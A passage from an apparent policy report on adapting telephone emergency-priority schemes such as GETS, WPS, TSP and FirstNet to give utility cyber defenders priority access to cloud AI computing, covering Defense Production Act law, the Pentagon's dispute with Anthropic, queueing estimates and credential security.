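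Congress will probably extend it again, perhaps in whatever spending bill passes by that date. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the likely outcomes as a large full-year package, another temporary law lasting into early 2027, or a mix of the two, and says a partial government shutdown is still possible. Congress extended it last December in the annual defense bill, but this year's version of that bill hasn't reached the Senate floor.

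Parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) remain in force during a lapse. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones during that time, but they can arguably still place rated orders under a rated contract signed earlier. An agency might therefore be able to use an existing rated contract for computing when it couldn't sign a new one. A few provisions also have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), including the section that protects companies from liability for obeying DPA orders and the section on voluntary agreements.

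Congress may also narrow the power. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend the act to September 2031 but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president would probably have to declare a national emergency before using priority orders to respond to an attack on power companies. He could do that in a day, but the bill would make it harder to use the orders to prepare before an emergency has begun. As of August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

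### Voluntary agreements between competitors

The act also allows the government to bring competing companies together to plan for an emergency, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. In June 2026, Trump invoked this power to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Michael Cadenazzi, the defence official in charge of industrial policy, said he had been working on an agreement since about September. If an agreement takes nine months or more to set up, starting one during an attack would be of little use, but cloud providers could use one beforehand to agree on whose work they would put first.

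Since the agreement is voluntary, companies would join only if they saw some advantage in it. The agreement might help with the problem that delayed priority service on mobile phones before 2001, when each carrier feared losing customers if it went first.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, defense officials warned Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that they might invoke the DPA against it or label it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to allow unrestricted military use of its technology by Friday of that week or risk losing its government contract.

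The dispute was about safeguards that stopped the military from using Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct surveillance inside the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the safeguards did not interfere with current operations. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

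Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*. The government doesn't appear to have carried out the DPA threat. The Pentagon instead barred the company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges were split, and Law360 reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

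The dispute was about what the military could do with a model, not whose requests the company served first. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or force it to produce something it considered unsafe. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, but lawyers could dispute whether limits on use count as such terms.

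An order for more computing on a company's usual terms would be much closer to what the government has done with gas, vaccines and bottled water. But Business Today calls the DPA "largely untested" on advanced AI, so a provider might still go to court. President Biden used it for a different purpose in 2023, to make AI companies share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order when he returned to office.

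The outcome also affects the capacity available to the Pentagon. While the ban stands, Pentagon staff can't turn to Anthropic in an emergency, however many machines the company has free.

### Wartime powers over communications

Under Section 706 of the Communications Act, the president can order carriers to put messages essential to national defense first during a war. If he proclaims a war or the threat of one, he can also suspend the rules for wired communications, close facilities, or have the government take them over, with compensation for the owners. The section has no expiry date, and he could act on the same day.

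It was written for telephone and telegraph companies, and it's doubtful that it covers cloud AI. A company that rents out GPUs or sells access to a model is not acting as a common carrier, so the power to order priority probably doesn't apply to that business. The power over wired facilities might cover the cables and network equipment that connect a data centre to its customers. Applying it to the chips would be a stretch, because they process information instead of carrying it.

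Section 706 could still matter to the power company, because the company's requests have to cross a network before they reach the model. But a criminal attack with no threat of war wouldn't allow the president to use the section's powers over wired networks. The president can use its powers over radio in other national emergencies, but those don't help with a shortage of computing.

### Permission to use a model is not capacity to run it

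Models that are good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so developers restrict them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders access to cyber capabilities that the company withholds from the public. The programme determines who may use a model, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised that approved defenders will also get computing power when demand is high.

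A GETS card gives its holder both permission and priority. If the power company's team has Daybreak approval but no priority, it may still have to wait for the model it is allowed to use. The wait may grow as OpenAI approves more defenders, since they are all likely to need the model at once when a flaw becomes public.

Buying priority separately might not solve this. Each Scale Tier purchase covers a single version of one model, so capacity the team had reserved on a public model wouldn't carry over to the restricted one. The team would need both approval for the restricted model and a reservation for it, if OpenAI sells one. A rated order might get the team plenty of machines without giving it permission to run the model it wanted.

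### Proposals for emergency priority

No published proposal seems to apply the telephone model to cloud AI, which would mean listing eligible users, building priority features into commercial AI services before an emergency, and paying the companies that provide them. The closest proposals deal with other parts of the problem.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) suggested using the DPA to build a public cloud. The government would use its priority over other buyers to purchase GPUs, and pay for them from the act's fund. Once they were installed, it could decide who used them without asking a commercial provider. The priority would apply to buying hardware, and the plan would not interfere with commercial customers' contracts for computing.

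A public cloud would cost more than priority on existing machines, because the government would have to buy enough GPUs for an emergency and replace them as they became obsolete. The planners of GETS avoided that expense by adding priority to the public telephone network. A public cloud would also be slow to expand in an emergency, though the government could clear less urgent work from it more easily than from a commercial cloud. Because the proposal gives research as a main purpose, the cloud would need its own rules for giving defenders priority over researchers.

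The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), produced with graduate researchers at Columbia University, calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority. It argues that interruptions in data centres can endanger vital national functions because government agencies and infrastructure now depend on AI. Its main concern is keeping data centres running, which is closer to TSP, the mandatory repair scheme, than to priority calling.

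The government has begun to use the DPA for the electricity that data centres need. In March 2026, Trump let the Department of Energy use Title I directly for energy contracts, and in April he issued determinations on the power grid and its equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. Rated orders for transformers could help a data centre stay open or expand, but they would not affect which customers it serves first.

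## Applying the telephone schemes to defensive AI work in the cloud

The three telephone schemes and FirstNet ration different things, and they differ in most of their practical arrangements too.

| | GETS | WPS | TSP | FirstNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource rationed | Trunks between telephone switches | Radio channels, then trunks | Repair crews, installers and spare circuits | Capacity for calls and data on AT&T's mobile network |
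| Who qualifies | People with essential jobs in government, critical industries and relief groups | The same people, in five ranks | Individual circuits that support listed functions | Public safety agencies, with utilities and relief groups in a second tier |
| Trigger | The caller dials an access number and a PIN | The caller dials *272 | A fault report, or an official's request for a new circuit | None, because priority is always on |
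| Legal basis | Contracts | FCC rules for carriers that volunteer, plus contracts | FCC rules, mandatory for circuit-switched voice | A 2012 law and a 25-year contract with AT&T |
| Who pays | The government | The government paid to adapt the networks, and users pay nothing extra | The user, for each circuit | Up to $6.5 billion of federal money for construction, then subscription fees |
| Can others be cut off? | No | The FCC allows it, and accounts of current practice conflict | Yes, if there is no spare circuit | Yes |
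| Routine or rare use? | Rare, apart from exercises | Rare, apart from exercises | Always in force, but most useful when crews are short | Routine |

CISA, which runs WPS, says in its *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) that WPS calls don't preempt calls in progress. But T-Mobile, one of the carriers, advertises "priority access and preemption" to agencies that register for WPS. Both could be right, since the FCC left preemption to the contracts between the Department of Homeland Security and each carrier.

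### What the schemes have in common

In all four schemes, users normally enrol before they need priority, and they get it on networks that private companies also use to serve the public. Eligibility depends on a person's job or a circuit's purpose, and carriers do not listen to GETS calls to check that they are important.

The schemes differ most in whether they take capacity from other users, which partly depends on how long those users would keep it. GETS never cuts off a call, because another call will end within seconds, while TSP lets carriers take a circuit because its customer may keep it for years. FirstNet is an exception, since AT&T can drop mobile connections even though most are short. But Congress set aside spectrum for FirstNet, and AT&T can sell the spare part only if emergency workers can take it back. People seem to accept losing capacity more easily when it was never fully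 theirs.

Neither CISA nor the FCC appears to have proposed a version of these schemes for AI, so any application to the cloud is inferred from how they work on telephone networks.

### Enrolling teams before an attack

The power company in the earlier example, which hackers are attacking through a flaw in its control software, already qualifies for GETS and WPS because energy is one of the 16 sectors on CISA's list. An AI scheme could start with the organizations that CISA has already approved, which would save much of the work of vetting them.

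GETS gives each person a PIN, but in the cloud, software makes most of the requests. TSP may be the better model here because it registers a circuit for a stated function. A power company could likewise register "checking control software for flaws" as a use, with a limit on how many copies of the AI it may run.

Some organizations will need to enrol late. According to GAO, the National Communications System gave out 1,956 GETS cards between 11 and 27 September 2001, and 1,027 during the 12 days it counted for Hurricane Katrina. Late AI users would be harder to help, because a new cardholder only has to dial a number, while a utility that has never used a provider's models would first have to connect its systems and decide which data the provider may see.

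A scheme also does little for people who never join. After the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that FirstNet had not been sufficiently available. *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that few local emergency workers had subscriptions. The Maui fire chief, Brad Ventura, wrote that his department wasn't using FirstNet devices at the time, though it is now adopting them. The likely equivalent in an AI scheme is a small water utility with no security team and nobody to handle enrollment.

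### Who turns priority on

Nobody has to remember to use priority that is always on, whereas on 11 September 2001 officials needed reminding to use their GETS cards. Always-on priority also helps on ordinary days. The police in Derry, New Hampshire, used to have trouble signing on from their cars for the evening shift because 3,300 high school students and their teachers had joined the mobile network when school let out. The problem ended when the department moved to FirstNet, according to Bratcher, in *Experience FirstNet*. As the FirstNet Authority's chief technology officer, he has an interest in the story, but it is plausible.

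Always-on priority would probably work badly for AI. A company that had it every day would have good reason to use it for every job, and priority jobs would soon stop being a small group. Users could instead ask for priority on each request, as OpenAI's customers do when they select Fast mode. CISA could also switch priority on for a whole industry during an attack.

FirstNet has something close to the second option. According to FirstNet Authority's *Emergency Management*, a public safety agency can raise the priority of other users, including utilities, during an incident. The power company could have modest priority in normal times and move up when CISA confirmed the attack.

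Within the company, the person who requests priority should be available when the attack begins. TSP once required federal agencies to have a very senior official approve each urgent request. The FCC dropped that rule in 2022, after the government complained of unnecessary delays. The official now has to understand why the service is needed, have authority to spend the money and work in telecommunications management. At the power company, the equivalent would probably be the head of security operations.

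### One credential for several providers

A GETS PIN works with any of the three long-distance carriers, but a WPS user who changes carriers has to ask their organization's point of contact to transfer the service, because the new carrier can't add it at the user's request.

An AI credential should work like a GETS PIN. Every provider would accept it, and CISA could issue or cancel it for all of them at once. But a call reaches the same telephone whichever carrier takes it, while two AI models may answer the same question differently. The team's software may also fail with the second model, or the company's lawyers may not have approved sending data to the second provider. A shared credential would therefore be useful only if the team had already done a trial run with that provider.

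### A marker that every layer honours

A GETS call carries its marker from network to network and loses its priority wherever the equipment doesn't recognize the marker. An AI request also passes through several systems, and any of them can delay it.

| Where the request can stall | Telephone equivalent | What priority would require |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own internet connection | The caller's line | TSP on the line if the carrier offers it, or a second connection |
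| The limit on the customer's account | Controls that block some calls in heavy congestion | An exemption, or a higher limit set in advance |
| The queue for a running model | The queue for a trunk | A place ahead of ordinary requests |
| Machines to run more copies of the model | Reserved trunks | Idle machines, or machines the provider can take back |
| Databases and tools that the AI system uses | The network at the other end of the call | Agreements with the companies that run them |

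The second row is probably the easiest to overlook. A priority request that exceeds the account's limit never reaches the queue, much as a WPS request could fail on the crowded signalling channel before the network had identified the caller. The marker would also need protection against forgery, and CSRIC's idea of a digital signature that each company verifies should work here.

GETS lets calls through when it can't check PINs. An AI scheme probably shouldn't do the same, because an unauthorized program could send thousands of requests, while an unauthorized GETS caller takes one trunk. It would be safer for each provider to keep its own copy of the credential list, so that it could keep checking credentials if the central system failed.

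### Waiting for a slot, or taking one

Suppose a provider has 100 equal slots, each running one job at a time, and all are busy. The wait formula for trunks, $W = h/(N - A_p)$, applies unchanged. In the table, a priority load of 5 means priority jobs occupy five slots on average.

| Average job | Example | Average wait, priority load 5 | Average wait, priority load 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | One request to a running model | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
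| 2 hours | An AI system searching a program for flaws | 76 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 30 days | Training a model | 7.6 hours | 6 days |

Hardly anyone would notice a wait of 0.3 seconds, so queuing may be enough for requests to a running model, and the provider wouldn't have to interrupt anyone. A two-hour search could also wait its turn without much harm at either load. But six days, or even 7.6 hours, is a long time to wait during an attack.

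The formula assumes priority and ordinary jobs have the same average length. If the power company's jobs are short but everyone else's last 30 days, its team still waits about 7.2 hours for its first slot (720 hours divided by 100). The team could then run its short jobs one after another in that slot.

Large jobs usually need many slots at once, which creates a further problem. If the power company needed ten slots while other customers' 30-day jobs filled them all, the provider would take about three days to collect ten. The slots that came free early would sit idle until then, for a total of about 14 slot-days. If one customer's 30-day training run filled all 100 slots, none would come free until it ended, an average of 15 days later.

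Large jobs therefore need preemption or a reserve. If a provider gave the two minutes' warning that AWS normally gives its Spot customers, it could free a slot in about two minutes, compared with the 7.6-hour queue. A provider can also use degradation, since a server usually handles many requests to a model at once. Slowing everyone's answers a little may do less harm than refusing some people.

### Whose work stops first

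A cloud provider could take machines in much the same order as carriers take circuits under TSP. It would start with idle machines and then take those it rents out as interruptible. Next, it might take machines from its own training and research, which it can pause without breaking a promise to a customer. It would take machines from customers who had paid for guaranteed capacity only if the other sources weren't enough.

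A cloud provider could easily copy the WPS practice of normally leaving 75% of channels to the public. If it had 100 slots, capped priority work at 25, and had defenders using 5, it would need to hold them back only if their demand grew more than fivefold.

The ban on preempting 911 calls would be harder to copy. Carriers know which calls are going to 911, but a cloud provider often doesn't know what its customers' machines are doing, and it might stop one that runs a hospital's scheduling system or a county's ambulance dispatch. The provider would have to ask customers to register such uses in advance. Some would forget, so it seems wise to take only interruptible machines for as long as possible.

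### Legal cover and payment

A cloud provider that displaces a customer risks being sued for breach of contract, so a cloud scheme would need something like TSP's proposed override of conflicting contracts. The law against unreasonable preference, which worried the telephone carriers, doesn't apply to cloud providers.

The simplest protection for a provider would be a clause in its standard terms saying that it may delay or move work during a government-declared emergency. Customers who disliked the clause might switch to a rival, so providers would need to adopt it together, perhaps through a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

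Emergency telephone calls cost very little. If the 27,058 GETS calls that got through during Hurricane Katrina had averaged three minutes at 10 cents a minute, the total would have been about $8,000. By comparison, running 100 machines for two weeks at an assumed $25 an hour each would cost $840,000. If the government paid the full cost, every enrolled company would have a reason to ask for as much computing as it could get.

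Charging users would discourage this, as the FCC intended TSP's fees to do. In 2009, carriers charged up to $100 to register a circuit and up to $10 a month after that, according to GAO. But WPS fees kept some state and local agencies from joining. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to pay providers to build the priority features, as it did for GETS, and for users to pay the ordinary price for their computing. Small utilities might need a subsidy.

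Under FirstNet, AT&T collects subscription fees from public safety agencies and is supposed to pay the FirstNet Authority $18 billion over 25 years, or about $720 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Staff Hoping for FirstNet Reauthorization This Year* (2026). Much of that money goes back into the network. The deal depended on giving AT&T valuable spectrum, and the government has no obvious equivalent to offer a cloud company.

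### Testing under load

CISA tells cardholders to use GETS routinely in exercises so that dialling it becomes a habit. The power company's team should send a few priority requests every month for the same reason. These would show whether the credentials still worked and whether the team remembered how to use them, but not what happens when the provider has no spare capacity.

In a laboratory, FirstNet uses equipment that imitates 6,000 smartphones sending messages, making calls and watching video, and researchers check that an emergency worker's device still gets service. Bratcher describes the method but gives no results. A cloud provider could run a similar test by filling a small group of machines with artificial work, then measuring how long priority requests take.

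The test results should include ordinary requests as well as priority ones, and count requests that the provider refuses before they reach a queue. The telephone completion rates left out both. Someone other than the scheme's managers should probably run the tests, or at least check them. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported that senior FirstNet Authority officials had tried to interfere with audits.

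### If defenders need most of the capacity

Priority calling works because emergency callers are a small part of the traffic. A governor makes one call at a time, but a security team can start a thousand copies of a program in a minute. In a large attack, every power company would want to do this, and so would the banks and hospitals that feared they were next. If their jobs needed all 100 slots, priority would help little.

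This may be the most serious objection to the analogy. The best reply is that much of the demand would be duplicated. Suppose 300 companies use the same control software and each wants 200 copies of a model to look for the flaw, or 60,000 in all. If the software's maker searched for it once with 2,000 copies and shared the fix, each company might need only ten copies to check its own systems, for a total of 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the reduction would be large on almost any assumptions. The scheme could therefore give the highest priority to work that helps everyone and cap the rest.

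The companies would have to trust the maker to share its findings quickly. They would also need some ranking among themselves if the caps weren't enough. GETS doesn't rank its callers, but the National Communications System told GAO that it could add the WPS priority levels to GETS if necessary. An AI scheme should probably have levels from the start, because its load is harder to predict.

### An attacker on the same cloud

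A hurricane doesn't compete with callers for the telephone network, but an attacker may well be renting machines from the same cloud provider as the defenders. If he is an ordinary customer, priority puts the defenders' requests ahead of his when the provider is at capacity. This gives them only a small advantage, since he may have done most of his work before the attack began.

It is much worse if the attacker has broken into the provider itself. He might be able to switch off the priority features or read the defenders' work, and the list of priority users would show him whom to watch. The telephone schemes guard against this last risk, and GAO reported that the full database of GETS and WPS subscribers was classified.

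Once an attacker was inside a provider's network, secrecy wouldn't help, and no priority scheme could make that network trustworthy again. CISA tells GETS users that they need a dial tone, and the equivalent for cloud AI is a provider still under its owners' control. The best protection a shared scheme can offer is credentials that work with several providers, as long as the attacker hasn't compromised them all. The most important work may need machines separate from the commercial cloud.

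### Stolen credentials

A stolen AI priority credential could do more harm than a stolen GETS card, which lets a thief make a free telephone call. The thief could run his attack tools ahead of other customers' work while crowding out the defenders. If he added 90 two-hour jobs to a legitimate load of 5 on the 100 slots, the defenders' average wait would rise from 76 seconds to 24 minutes.

Providers can limit the harm by capping the number of slots each credential can use. With a cap of five, the same thief would add about four seconds to the wait. Providers can also accept a credential only from a registered device, much as WPS works only on an approved phone, and look for unusual use, as telephone carriers do with GETS PINs. The credential should give only priority, so that a thief couldn't use it to reach a restricted model.

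These precautions could also lock out the real defenders. A company under attack may have lost its registered computers or shut down its login system, and its staff may be working from home on borrowed laptops. Someone would have to answer the telephone at any hour, check who was calling and restore their access. The attacker might call too, so the identity check couldn't rely on the company's own systems.

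### What counts as defensive

The provider could not reliably tell from a single request whether a user wanted to fix a flaw in control software or exploit it, especially during an attack.

The telephone schemes avoid this problem because users are approved in advance and their individual calls aren't assessed. An AI scheme could similarly approve organizations for registered functions and review their use afterwards, much as TSP users have to account for urgent installations. Reviewers would catch some abuse late, but the risk of losing priority would give companies a reason to follow the rules.

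Someone still has to control the list, and there could be a long argument about who, as there is now over FirstNet. The House bill to extend the FirstNet Authority would move power from its board, which must include people with public safety backgrounds, to NTIA, which would have to approve many of its actions. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police organization, opposes this, and its executive director called it "a threat to officer and public safety". The National League of Cities supports the bill. Mollenkamp reported on 12 November 2026 that the Senate had neither taken up the House bill nor introduced its own.

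An AI scheme would also raise arguments about military use. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some companies might suspect that the government would use a defensive scheme to get priority for other work. The rules could exclude offensive operations, since the military can buy AI for those under its own contracts. A board that included utilities and cloud providers would make this exclusion more credible, though it might be slower to add new users.

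### Providers that aren't common carriers

The FCC could make TSP mandatory for telephone companies because they are common carriers, but it probably couldn't do the same to a company that rents out GPUs. Without a mandate, cloud providers could refuse to join, or could leave when the scheme became inconvenient.

GETS and WPS show that a scheme can work without compulsion if the government pays for it. The FCC's 2022 rules are also a useful model for a mixed arrangement. A company can choose whether to offer TSP on its internet-based services, but if it does, it must follow the same rules as everyone else. Cloud providers could sign contracts with common terms, so that a priority request meant the same thing to each of them.

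The weakness of relying on persuasion is that it is slow, as the long wait for mobile priority showed. Cloud computing has fewer large companies to persuade, but each would have more reason to wait for the others.

### A dedicated reserve

The government could keep some machines for defenders only, instead of sharing commercial ones. A reserve is the best option for large jobs and for cases where a provider is compromised. It would be available immediately and wouldn't interrupt anyone.

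The reserve's size is fixed, but nobody knows how large the next emergency will be. By Erlang's formula, a reserve of ten slots would turn away about 2% of jobs at a load of 5 and 54% at a load of 20. On most days it would be mostly idle.

The arrangement for FirstNet's spectrum suggests a cheaper way to maintain the reserve. A cloud provider could rent it out on the same terms as Spot Instances, except that only defenders could reclaim it. This wouldn't protect against an attacker inside the provider, so the government might still want a few machines of its own.

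### Ordinary contracts

Letting each company buy the capacity it needs may be simpler. OpenAI and others already sell reserved capacity, and a company can buy it without the government approving its work or putting it on a list.

The drawback of reserving capacity is that companies pay all year for what they need only on the worst few days. Many would buy less and hope it was enough, and a small water utility wouldn't buy any.

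The government could instead pay providers for the right to call up machines at short notice. If providers charged a tenth of the normal price to keep 100 machines on call, a year would cost the same as 3,650 machine-days at the normal price, and using all 100 for three days would add 300 more. Renting them all year would cost the same as 36,500. The one-tenth price is an assumption, and providers might want much more, since their other customers would also want machines in an emergency that affects every defender at once. But the government could assign the machines to whoever needed them, including the water utility.
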